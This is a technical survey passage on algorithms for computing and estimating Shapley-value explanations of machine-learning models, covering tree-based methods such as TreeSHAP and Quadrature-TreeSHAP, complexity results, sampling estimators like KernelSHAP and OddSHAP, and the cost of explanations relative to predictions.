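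TreeSHAP runs in $O(TLD^2)$ time for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and a maximum depth of $D$. Each leaf has at most $D$ features on its path, and removing one from the list takes up to $D$ steps. With 100 features and a depth of 10, the factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, from enumerating every subset of features is replaced by $D^2 = 100$. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

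### Interaction values

A Shapley value combines a feature's separate effect with its share of any interactions. Lundberg and colleagues separate the two with Shapley interaction values, which assign a number to every pair of features:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{2\,(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

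The expression in brackets measures how much more the two features contribute together than separately. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its Shapley value leaves its main effect.

In the loan example from the beginning, income and debt add 15 points more together than separately, with or without account age. The coalitions with and without account age each have a weight of 1/4, so the interaction value is $\tfrac14(15) + \tfrac14(15) = 7.5$. The interaction value is 2.5 for debt and account age, and 0 for income and account age. Income's main effect is then $17.5 - 7.5 = 10$ and debt's is $25 - 7.5 - 2.5 = 15$. These match the points each feature adds on its own, because the example has no three-way interaction.

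For trees, Lundberg and colleagues run TreeSHAP twice for each feature $j$, once with $j$ always present and once with $j$ always absent. Half the difference between the two results for feature $i$ is $\Phi_{ij}$. Repeating this for every feature takes $O(TMLD^2)$ time, so the running time again depends on the number of features, $M$. With the 784 pixels of a small image as features, there are more than 300,000 pairs.

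### Parallel processing and stored results

Some later algorithms keep TreeSHAP's method of counting but reorganise the work. GPUTreeSHAP (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2022) runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. It splits the trees into separate paths from root to leaf and groups paths of similar size to use the whole chip (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, 2026). The number of steps still grows as $O(TLD^2)$, but many run at the same time.

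Yang's Fast TreeSHAP (2022) has two versions. Version 1 reduces the constant factors, and version 2 precomputes the results for every combination of tests that a row could pass on each path. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the time for this preparation as $O(L2^DD)$ for one tree, after which each row takes only $O(LD)$. Ignoring constant factors, the preparation saves more time than it takes after about $2^D/(D-1)$ rows, which is 114 rows at a depth of 10 and more than 4,000 at a depth of 16. Version 2 is therefore useful for explaining a whole table with shallow trees, but not for explaining a single decision with deep ones.

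*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) compared these programs on the KDD Cup 1999 data, a standard benchmark for detecting network intrusions. The XGBoost model had 100 trees of depth 6, and the programs explained its predictions for almost three million rows. The SHAP library took 51 minutes, Fast TreeSHAP version 2 took just over six minutes, and GPUTreeSHAP took 7.9 seconds.

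### Background data and Woodelf

The interventional definition requires a different calculation, because absent features take their values from background rows. With a single background row, every test on a path has one of four outcomes. If both rows would continue towards the leaf, the test has no effect. If neither would, no coalition reaches the leaf. If only the applicant's value leads there, the feature must be present, and if only the background value does, the feature must be absent. When a leaf with the value $c$ needs $a$ features to be present and $b$ to be absent, its contributions are

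$$\frac{c}{a\binom{a+b}{a}} \;\text{ for each feature that must be present,} \qquad \frac{-c}{b\binom{a+b}{a}} \;\text{ for each that must be absent}$$

where $\binom{a+b}{a}$ is the number of ways to choose $a$ features from $a+b$.

We can compare the applicant above with a background row that has low debt, a low income, an old account and a predicted risk of 10%. A combination of the two rows reaches leaf D if it takes debt and account age from the applicant, so each of these features receives 40 points. It reaches leaf C if it takes debt from the applicant but account age from the background row, which gives debt 20 points and account age −20. It reaches leaf A if it takes debt from the background row, which gives debt −10. No combination reaches leaf B, because both rows have low incomes. In total, debt receives 50 points, account age 20 and income 0, which add up to the 70-point difference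 between the two predictions.

The usual approach repeats this for every background row and averages the results. With $n$ rows to explain and $m$ background rows, that takes $nm$ comparisons. PLTreeShap, introduced by Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci in 2023, needs an amount of computation that grows with $n + m$ instead. Nadel and Wettenstein's program Woodelf scales the same way and suits both CPUs and GPUs.

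For each leaf, Woodelf turns a row into a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every test where the row would continue towards the leaf. At leaf D, the applicant's string is 111 and the background row's is 010. Rows with the same string have the same effect on that leaf's contributions, so the program only needs to count how many background rows have each string. It then calculates and stores the average contribution for every string that a row to be explained could have, so that explaining a row only requires looking up the stored numbers. The program can also produce path-dependent values by replacing the counts with shares from the tree's training record.

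The disadvantage is that the preparation grows as $3^D$. A path with six tests has 729 pairs of strings to consider, while one with 16 has 43 million. Nadel and Wettenstein acknowledge that older programs may be faster for very deep trees or small datasets.

Using almost five million background rows from the KDD data, Woodelf took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU, while PLTreeShap took 44 minutes. Nadel and Wettenstein estimate that the SHAP library's method would take eight years and GPUTreeSHAP three months. The eight-year figure is an extrapolation, since the SHAP library uses at most 100 background rows. Analysts who need only 100 rows don't have to run a calculation this large.

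### Linear TreeSHAP and rounding errors

Linear TreeSHAP, by Yu and colleagues, removes one factor of $D$ from the running time without exponentially growing precomputation. It treats the list of totals as a polynomial in $y$ and adds the polynomials of neighbouring leaves before applying the Shapley weights, so it applies the weights once per branch instead of once per leaf.

Leaves at different depths have polynomials of different degrees, which need different weights. The solution is to add a null player, a feature with factors $z = o = 1$. This multiplies the polynomial by $1 + y$ and leaves the attributions unchanged. For account age at leaf D, the polynomial becomes

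$$(0.2 + 0.9y + y^2)(1 + y) = 0.2 + 1.1y + 1.9y^2 + y^3$$

The weights for four features are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, and the weighted sum is again 0.55. After enough such multiplications, all the polynomials have the same degree, so the algorithm can add them. The running time falls to $O(LD)$ for each tree.

Linear TreeSHAP stores each polynomial as its values at a set of fixed points so that it can multiply and divide quickly. It later has to convert these values back into a weighted sum of coefficients, which can greatly magnify rounding errors. Li, Yu and Low (2026) report in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that the conversion's condition number, which measures how much it can magnify small errors, grows exponentially with tree depth and is already above 100,000 at a depth of 20. In their tests, Linear TreeSHAP's error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own method.

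The original TreeSHAP has a milder form of the problem. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu found that its attributions did not add up correctly in trees deeper than 32 levels. Many users will never encounter either problem, because XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6.

### An integral instead of a count

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which Wettenstein and colleagues released in May 2026, does not count coalitions by size at all. Imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If feature $i$ arrives at time $p$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $p$. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's expected contribution at time $p$, averaged over all times. For one leaf, this gives

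$$\phi_i = c\,(o_i - z_i) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} \bigl[(1-p)\,z_j + p\,o_j\bigr]\,dp$$

For account age at leaf D, the product is $(0.4 + 0.6p)(0.5 + 0.5p)$, and its integral is 0.55, the same number as before.

A standard technique called Gauss–Legendre quadrature calculates such integrals from a few well-chosen points. With $n$ points, it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to $2n - 1$. Two points are enough for the example. The product is about 0.319 at $p = 0.211$ and 0.781 at $p = 0.789$, and their average is 0.55.

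Eight points give exact results for paths with up to 16 different features. For paths with more features, the result is approximate, but the error is smaller than the rounding error in the 32-bit numbers that XGBoost returns. Wettenstein and colleagues tested trees with up to 48 different features on a path and saw no practical improvement from using more than eight points. The method is also numerically stable, because every factor in the product lies between 0 and 1 and no large numbers cancel out.

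Li and colleagues had already used the same integral three months earlier in TreeGrad-Shap, with more points for deeper trees. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods are algebraically equivalent for single features. They contributed the fixed number of points, an extension to interactions, and fast code for both processors and GPUs. With the number of points fixed, the cost per prediction no longer includes a factor for depth:

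| Algorithm | Cost per prediction | Preparation exponential in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | $O(TL2^M)$ | No |
| TreeSHAP, GPUTreeSHAP, Fast TreeSHAP version 1 | $O(TLD^2)$ | No |
| Fast TreeSHAP version 2 | $O(TLD)$ | Yes, $2^D$ |
| Woodelf | $O(TLD)$ | Yes, $3^D$ |
| Linear TreeSHAP, TreeGrad-Shap | $O(TLD)$ | No |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP with eight points | $O(TL)$ | No |

Wettenstein and colleagues tested their method on 12 XGBoost models: a small, a large and an unevenly grown one for each of four datasets. The datasets had between 8 and 784 features, and the largest model had 10,000 trees. On a CPU, the method explained 1,000 rows 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. On a GPU, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeSHAP on the 11 models that GPUTreeSHAP could handle.

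The speedup was largest for big models. Both methods took about 0.003 seconds on the small model of Californian house prices, but on 10,000 trees trained to recognise images of clothing, the time fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds.

The speedup was larger for pairwise interactions, because the new method considers only pairs of features that occur on the same path. Wettenstein and colleagues tested this by explaining 100 rows. On a CPU, their method was 3.8 to 58 times faster than TreeSHAP on the ten models that TreeSHAP could finish within ten minutes. On a GPU, GPUTreeSHAP was faster than their method on three of 11 models. The developers made these measurements themselves on a single machine, so the exact ratios may differ on other hardware.

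The method is now in general use. The XGBoost developers made it their standard TreeSHAP implementation in version 3.3.0 (XGBoost, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, 2026). The release also added exact attributions and interaction values for trees that predict several quantities at once (XGBoost, July 2026). The SHAP library uses XGBoost's own code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so SHAP users benefit once they update XGBoost. Interventional values still need a separate algorithm.

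### Which cases are tractable

Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. TreeSHAP meets this standard, unlike listing all coalitions.

Researchers show that a problem is probably intractable by comparing it with problems that have no known fast solution. One such problem is deciding whether any combination of true and false inputs makes a logical formula true. It belongs to NP, a class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Counting the combinations that make the formula true belongs to a class called #P, pronounced "sharp P". Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since the count shows whether there are any such combinations. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem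 in #P, and NP-hard is defined the same way for NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard or NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output. It is at least as hard because, by efficiency, subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the average output.

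The other direction again groups coalitions by size. Suppose each feature $j$ matches the applicant's value with probability $p_j$. Van den Broeck and colleagues raise this probability to $(p_j + z)/(1 + z)$ for a chosen number $z$. The model's average output, multiplied by a known factor, is then a polynomial in $z$ whose coefficients are the total values of the coalitions of each size. Computing the average for enough different values of $z$ gives equations that determine these totals, and the Shapley values follow from them.

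Exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for linear regression and decision trees when features are independent, because the average outputs of these models are easy to compute. Computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression if the output is a probability, and for neural networks that use the same S-shaped curve. Intuitively, averaging a curve that rises steeply at a threshold is close to counting how many combinations of inputs exceed that threshold.

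Van den Broeck and colleagues also cite a result by Arenas and colleagues, who found a polynomial-time method for computing Shapley values for certain logical circuits with independent yes-or-no inputs. In these circuits, the branches of an OR are never true together, and the branches of an AND share no inputs. A decision tree with yes-or-no inputs and outputs fits this description because each path is an AND of tests on different features, and no row can follow two paths.

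Conditional Shapley values are much harder to compute when features are correlated. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them exactly is NP-hard even for trivial models when the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which they depend on one another only through a single shared cause. When the distribution is given by the rows of a table, the problem is #P-hard. These results are consistent with TreeSHAP's speed because its path-dependent values are generally not the true conditional ones.

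Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the analysis to the other definitions of absence:

| Model | Fixed baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, regression ensembles | Tractable | Tractable | Tractable for independent features, hard for the rows of a table |
| Hard-voting tree ensembles | Hard | Hard | Hard |
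| Neural networks with S-shaped units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The difference between the two kinds of ensemble comes from additivity. A regression ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, so an algorithm can compute attributions for each tree separately and add them. In a hard-voting ensemble, each tree votes for a class and the output is the class with the most votes. Whether one tree's vote changes the output depends on how the other trees vote, so the trees' attributions don't add up to the ensemble's. Small trees together can also represent a complicated logical formula, with each tree checking one part of it.

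Users can often avoid this problem by explaining a different output. Marzouk and colleagues note that a forest remains tractable if it averages its trees' probabilities, which they call soft voting, because its output is then a sum over the trees. A gradient-boosted classifier adds up its trees' scores, then converts the total into a probability and then a class. TreeSHAP can explain the total score exactly, but not the final approve-or-reject decision.

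Marzouk and colleagues show that Shapley values for neural networks are hard to compute even with a fixed baseline, the simplest definition, where every coalition needs only one model call. These results describe how worst-case computation grows with the number of features, so they do not rule out exact values for small problems. A network with 10 inputs and a fixed baseline requires 1,024 model calls, which is often feasible.

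## Estimating Shapley values for any model by sampling

TreeSHAP is fast because it uses the tests and leaves of each tree. Analysts rarely have such a shortcut for neural networks, or for models they can run but not inspect, so they estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. The methods below need only the outputs $v(S)$ for the coalitions they choose, so they work with any model and any definition of absence. A method's budget is the number of coalitions it evaluates. Each coalition takes one model call with a fixed baseline, or one call per background row under the interventional definition.

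### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of arrival, so the simplest estimate is an average over some of them:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in that order, and record how much the output changes as each one arrives.
3. Repeat with new random orders, then average the changes recorded for each feature.

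Each order needs $M-1$ new outputs, because every order shares the same empty and full coalitions. As in the loan table, the changes in each order add up to the same total, so the estimates satisfy efficiency even when the sample is small.

If a feature's contribution has a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ across all orders, the typical error after $K$ random orders is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

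For the loan applicant, income adds 10 points in half of the orders and 25 in the other half, so $\sigma$ is 7.5. After 100 random orders, the estimate is typically about 0.75 points from the true value of 17.5. Reducing the error to 0.075 points takes 10,000 orders. The squared error falls in proportion to $1/K$. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives this rate for any average of independent, unbiased estimates.

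The formula does not include the number of features, but each order gets longer as features are added. With 100 features, 100 orders require about 9,900 coalitions. One order is enough for a feature that does not interact with others, so all of the sampling error comes from interactions.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Following each random order with its reverse makes the estimates more accurate. In the loan example, income adds 10 points in the order "income, debt, account age" and 25 in the reverse order, which average to its exact Shapley value of 17.5. Doing the same with any other order in the loan table also gives the exact values for all three features. When two features interact, the one added second gets credit for the whole interaction, so averaging an order with its reverse splits that credit equally between them. The averages are exact here because the loan model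 has no three-way interaction.

Adding the features in reverse order produces the complements of the original coalitions, where the complement of $S$ contains all the features outside $S$. Other estimators can also evaluate the complement of every coalition they sample, a technique called paired sampling.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. The Shapley value depends only on the differences between the outputs of complementary coalitions. Suppose feature $i$ joins $S$, and let $R$ contain all the features outside $S \cup \{i\}$. The Shapley formula gives the same weight to $i$ joining $S$ and to $i$ joining $R$, and the two contributions add up to

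$$\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\bigr] - \bigl[v(S) - v(R \cup \{i\})\bigr]$$

Each bracket compares a coalition with its complement. In the loan example, the risk is 30% with income alone and 40% with debt and account age together. If both figures were 20 points higher, none of the attributions would change.

Any value function is therefore the sum of an odd part, which determines the Shapley values, and an even part, which has no effect on them:

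$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac12\bigl[v(S) - v(F \setminus S)\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \tfrac12\bigl[v(S) + v(F \setminus S)\bigr]$$

In a random sample without pairs, the even part adds noise. Paired sampling separates it from the odd part.

### KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

In permutation sampling, each output helps to estimate at most two features, the one that has just arrived and the one that arrives next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every output to estimate all the features at once. It approximates the value function by a sum with one number per feature,

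$$v(S) \approx v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

and chooses the numbers that minimise the weighted squared error over all coalitions, on the condition that they add up to $v(F) - v(\varnothing)$. The weight of a coalition is

$$w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

For four features, the weights are:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $3/(4 \times 1 \times 3) = 1/4$ |
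| 2 | 6 | $3/(6 \times 2 \times 2) = 1/8$ |
| 3 | 4 | $3/(4 \times 3 \times 1) = 1/4$ |

For the empty and full coalitions, the formula would divide by zero. The condition on the total takes their place.

To see why the solution is the Shapley value, imagine moving a small amount of credit from feature $k$ to feature $i$. This changes the fit only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. At the minimum, such a move cannot reduce the error, which requires

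$$\phi_i - \phi_k = \frac{\sum_T w(T \cup \{i\})\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{k\})\bigr]}{\sum_T w(T \cup \{i\})}$$

where $T$ runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature. The weights give each size of $T$ the same total. With four features, $T$ can be empty (weight 1/4), have one member (two coalitions with a weight of 1/8 each) or have two members (1/4). The difference between two attributions is therefore the average effect of having $i$ in a coalition instead of $k$, with every size of $T$ counting equally.

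The Shapley formula gives the same difference. Subtracting the formula for $k$ from the formula for $i$ leaves the same brackets, each with a weight of $1/\bigl[(M-1)\binom{M-2}{|T|}\bigr]$, so every size of $T$ again has the same total weight. The differences and the overall sum all agree, so every attribution does too. In the loan example, replacing debt with income lowers the risk by 5 points when account age is absent and by 10 when it is present. The average change is −7.5 points, which equals the difference between the two attributions, 17.5 − 25.

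According to Fumagalli and colleagues, Charnes and colleagues proved the theorem in 1988. Solving the full regression would still require every coalition, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and fits the regression to the sample. The estimates become exact as the sample grows to include all coalitions, a property called consistency.

### Sampling by coalition size

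KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions more often than mid-sized ones. With 100 features, it draws a coalition of one feature about 25 times as often as a coalition of 50. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, instead picks a coalition size, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. It is named after the leverage score, which measures how strongly a regression depends on one row of its data. To keep the regression's target the same, Leverage SHAP divides each sampled coalition's weight by its probability of selection.

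The method has a guarantee, which Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, restate. With a budget on the order of

$$M \log\frac{M}{\delta} + \frac{M}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

coalitions, the weighted squared error of the fit is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times that of the best possible fit, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. The necessary budget therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The excess over the best fit is proportional to the squared error of the attributions, so the guarantee limits that error too. The limit is tighter for models with weak interactions, because a simple sum fits them well.

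In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a rule between these two, which chooses size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(M-s)}$. With 100 features, this makes size 1 about five times as likely as size 50. Li and colleagues prove that this rule minimises their worst-case bound on the budget for unbiased KernelSHAP, which averages the sampled outputs directly instead of solving a regression. Under this rule, the bound grows in proportion to $M$, compared with $M \log M for the other two. The proof assumes that the outputs stay within a fixed range as the number of features grows. Without this assumption, the rule can do worse than Leverage SHAP's by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, as an example by Chen and colleagues shows.

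### Subtracting the average output

Unbiased KernelSHAP multiplies each sampled output by a known factor. It then adds the result to the estimates for the features in the coalition and subtracts it from the estimates for the others. The method needs little memory, but its estimates are noisy when the outputs are large. For example, if all of a model's outputs lie between 60% and 70%, it adds and subtracts multiples of numbers near 65 to find effects of a few points.

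Adalina reduces this noise by subtracting a constant $\gamma$ from every output. This leaves the Shapley values unchanged, but the squared error of the estimates depends on the average of $(v(S) - \gamma)^2$, which is smallest when $\gamma$ is the average output. Adalina estimates that average output from the same sample.

Li and colleagues also worked out when pairing helps estimators of this kind. Pairing reduces the error if the product of the outputs for complementary coalitions is positive on average, which is always true for probabilities. Other outputs, such as log-odds, can be negative, and if complementary coalitions tend to have outputs of opposite sign, the difference between them is larger than either output and pairing can increase the error.

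Li and colleagues tested Adalina on gradient-boosted models for 12 datasets. They used 1,000 coalitions per feature for nine datasets, 100 per feature for two with 561 and 784 features, and 20 per feature for an image dataset with 3,072 features. Adalina did well across a wider family of scores that do not have to satisfy efficiency, but for the Shapley value itself, unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes significantly more accurate. Unbiased KernelSHAP can subtract an amount that grows with coalition size, which Li and colleagues suggest may fit the outputs better than a constant.

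### Interaction terms in the regression

KernelSHAP's sum has no terms for interactions, so in a small sample they distort the estimates. PolySHAP adds a coefficient $\beta_T$ for each chosen group of features $T$, which counts only when the whole group is present. It then divides each coefficient equally among the group's members, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did with interactions:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i + \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

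The estimates are consistent whichever groups the analyst includes, but there can be too many groups to include them all. Sixty features form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples, and the regression needs at least as many coalitions as it has coefficients.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as PolySHAP with terms for all pairs of features, as long as the sample is large enough to fit PolySHAP. Paired sampling therefore gives the benefit of the pair terms without having to fit them. When both methods use paired sampling, PolySHAP improves on KernelSHAP only once it includes terms for triples of features.

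The tests covered 15 models, with 30 predictions each and up to 20,000 coalitions per prediction. With pairing, the version with all triples was the most accurate on five tables with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a small share of the triples, and the improvement was modest.

### Boosted trees as a stand-in

Another approach is to train a gradient-boosted ensemble to predict $v(S)$. Each sampled coalition is a row of ones and zeros marking which features are present. The ensemble finds important interactions without being given a list of candidates, and a version of TreeSHAP then calculates the ensemble's exact Shapley values.

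But these values explain the ensemble, not the original model. If the ensemble cannot reproduce $v$ exactly, part of the error remains no matter how many coalitions the analyst evaluates. This is the bias of a stand-in model. Witter, Liu and Musco removed it in 2025 with a method called regression adjustment. If $\hat v$ is the ensemble's approximation, additivity gives

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(\hat v) + \phi_i(v - \hat v)$$

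TreeSHAP calculates the first term exactly. A sampling method estimates the second, which is the Shapley value of the residual, the part of the output that the ensemble failed to predict. If the ensemble fits well, the residual is small, so the sampling error is small too.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which extends this method to interaction values for groups of any size. In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than earlier interaction estimators, often by several orders of magnitude. The earlier estimators included ProxySPEX, which was designed for language models.

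The correction reliably helps with ordinary Shapley values, but for interactions the random error it adds can exceed the bias it removes. For a budget of $m$ coalitions, Thies and colleagues show that the upper limit on the correction's variance scales as $(\log M)/m$ for single features and as $M^{k-1}/m$ for groups of $k$ features. With $M = 100$ features, the numerator is about 5 for single features, 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples.

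Their tests on 32 tabular datasets followed this pattern. The correction improved estimates of pairwise interactions when there were few features or the budget was large, but for interactions among larger groups it could reduce accuracy even with a moderate number of features and a large budget. Thies and colleagues recommend using it for interactions only with fewer than 30 features, or with a budget far above $M^{k-1}$. When they explained pairwise interactions in CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower and did not improve the result.

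### The odd-function estimator

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which uses trees only to decide which interactions to include in a regression. The regression is consistent, so it needs no residual correction.

Each term of the regression corresponds to a group $T$ and has the value

$$\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

This is 1 if the coalition contains an even number of the group's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. If the group has an odd number of members, replacing a coalition with its complement changes the sign, so the term belongs to the odd part of the value function. Terms for groups of two or four belong to the even part and cannot affect the Shapley values, so OddSHAP leaves them out.

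OddSHAP evaluates pairs of complementary coalitions, trains a boosted ensemble on the outputs, and picks the strongest interactions among groups of three, five or more features. By default, it allows one regression term for every ten coalitions. If it can evaluate fewer than ten coalitions per feature, it returns the ensemble's own Shapley values.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on eight models with about 100 coalitions per feature. These are the mean squared errors for four of the models:

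| Model's task (features) | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Trees, uncorrected | Trees, corrected | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14) | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.00036 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Cancer (30) | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00042 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| Health survey (79) | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00070 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime (101) | 2.7 | 0.75 | 5.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

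The outputs have different units, so errors are comparable only within a row. The budgets ranged from 1,440 coalitions for the film reviews to 11,126 for the crime data. Across all eight models, Leverage SHAP's error was 3 to 16 times lower than permutation sampling's, and the residual correction reduced the tree method's error by a factor of 1.4 to 12. OddSHAP had the best average rank, but the corrected tree method did better on the two neural networks, one for film reviews and one for images.

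The best method also depends on how the model's features interact. A method by Zhou and colleagues assumes that groups of five or more features never interact. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the boosted-tree cancer model, but 35 times OddSHAP's on the film-review network, where it was also less accurate than permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among five or more features are negligible in the tree models but substantial in the neural networks.

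### How many features the tests cover

| Estimator | Released | Features | Models explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolySHAP | January 2026 | 8–101 | Mainly random forests, plus image and text networks |
| OddSHAP | February 2026 | 14–101 | XGBoost models, one image network, one text network |
| Adalina | April 2026 | 32–3,072 | Tree models |
| ProxySHAP | May 2026 | Up to more than 1,000 | Tree models and several kinds of neural network |

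ProxySHAP's test with more than 1,000 features measured pairwise interactions, not ordinary Shapley values.

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact Shapley values. Thies and colleagues computed these by evaluating every coalition only for problems with up to 25 features. For larger problems, they used models with a faster exact method, mainly tree ensembles, and artificial functions with known values. Most of the evidence on estimators' accuracy with hundreds or thousands of features therefore comes from tree models, which don't need sampling.

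Tests on tree models may also favour estimators that use trees as a stand-in for the model. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of models. The CLIP test had about 60 to 72 features and no exact values to compare with, so they measured how well the explanations predicted changes in the output when parts of the image and text were removed or restored.

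## What an explanation costs compared with a prediction

An explanation can take hundreds of times as much computation as the prediction it explains and still finish in less than a millisecond. The cost ratio measures the relative expense:

$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{\text{computation needed to explain one prediction}}{\text{computation needed to make it}}$$

Counting operations gives a rough value for each kind of classical model, which we can then compare with measured times.

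### Counting the operations

A linear model with 20 features needs 20 multiplications and 20 additions to make a prediction. Each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, so computing all 20 takes 20 subtractions and 20 multiplications once the means are known. The explanation therefore takes about as much computation as the prediction. This remains true with more features because, as *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) notes, the computation needed for the explanation is also proportional to the number of features.

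For a tree with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, a prediction takes six tests. TreeSHAP's bound of $LD^2$ gives $64 \times 36 = 2{,}304$ steps, so the ratio of explanation steps to prediction steps is 384 before constant factors. An ensemble multiplies both counts by the number of trees, so the ratio stays the same.

Deeper trees have much higher ratios. If every path has the full depth $D$, the tree has $2^D$ leaves and the ratio is $D \times 2^D$, which is 2,048 at a depth of 8 and more than a million at a depth of 16. Deep trees usually have fewer leaves than this. One house-price model from Wettenstein and colleagues had a depth of 16 but only about 3,700 leaves per tree, which gives a ratio of roughly 59,000.

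The quadrature method visits all 127 nodes of the 64-leaf tree (63 tests and 64 leaves) and carries eight numbers at each. That makes 1,016 numbers, or about 169 for each test in the prediction.

The number of predictions KernelSHAP needs for one explanation is the number of coalitions times the number of background rows, since each combination requires a model call. The SHAP library evaluates $2M + 2{,}048$ coalitions by default for $M$ features, or 2,088 for 20 features. With 100 background rows, one explanation takes 208,800 predictions. The R package *kernelshap* defaults to 200 background rows and uses every coalition for models with up to eight features, which comes to about 51,000 predictions for eight features.

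| Model and method | Prediction | Explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 20 features | 40 operations | 40 operations | 1 |
| 64-leaf tree, quadrature | 6 tests | 1,016 numbers | 169 |
| 64-leaf tree, TreeSHAP | 6 tests | 2,304 steps | 384 |
| Any model with 20 features, KernelSHAP | 1 model call | 208,800 model calls | 208,800 |

KernelSHAP can be faster than TreeSHAP for a deep tree with few features, according to MathWorks' *Shapley Values for Machine Learning Model*, which documents the company's own software. With four features, for example, KernelSHAP has at most 16 coalitions to evaluate, however many leaves the tree has.

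### Measured times

Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, timed predictions and TreeSHAP explanations on the same computer. The models detected attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 features of their network traffic. They were a decision tree and a random forest of 150 trees, both with a maximum depth of 20, and an XGBoost model of 300 trees with a maximum depth of 8. These are the times per row in microseconds (millionths of a second):

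| Model | Rows in one batch | Prediction | Explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 49 | 1,255 | 25 |
| Decision tree | 5,000 | 0.09 | 1,129 | 13,026 |
| Random forest | 1 | 14,148 | 125,572 | 9 |
| Random forest | 5,000 | 5.0 | 140,152 | 28,217 |
| XGBoost | 1 | 267 | 3,321 | 12 |
| XGBoost | 5,000 | 0.82 | 294 | 358 |

The ratios for single rows are far below the operation counts because starting the prediction software takes much longer than following a few tests, and the time for a single row includes all of that startup. The forest took 14 milliseconds to predict one row and only 25 to predict 5,000. Its explanations took about the same time per row in both cases, but its predictions took far less time per row in the larger batch, so its ratio rose from 9 to 28,217.

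In large batches, the measurements are closer to the counts. Explaining a prediction from the forest took 124 times as long as explaining one from the single tree, in line with the forest's 150 trees. For XGBoost, a complete tree of depth 8 has 511 nodes, so the quadrature count gives a ratio of at most 511. The measured ratio was 358.

The forest's explanations took 476 times as long as XGBoost's, even though it had half as many trees. Depth is one reason, since $D^2$ is 400 at a depth of 20 and 64 at a depth of 8, and deeper trees can have many more leaves. The software is probably another reason, because Tolay used XGBoost 3.4.0, which includes the quadrature method, while the forest came from a different library. Tolay timed the explanations of 5,000 rows only once for each model, so small differences between the times are unreliable.

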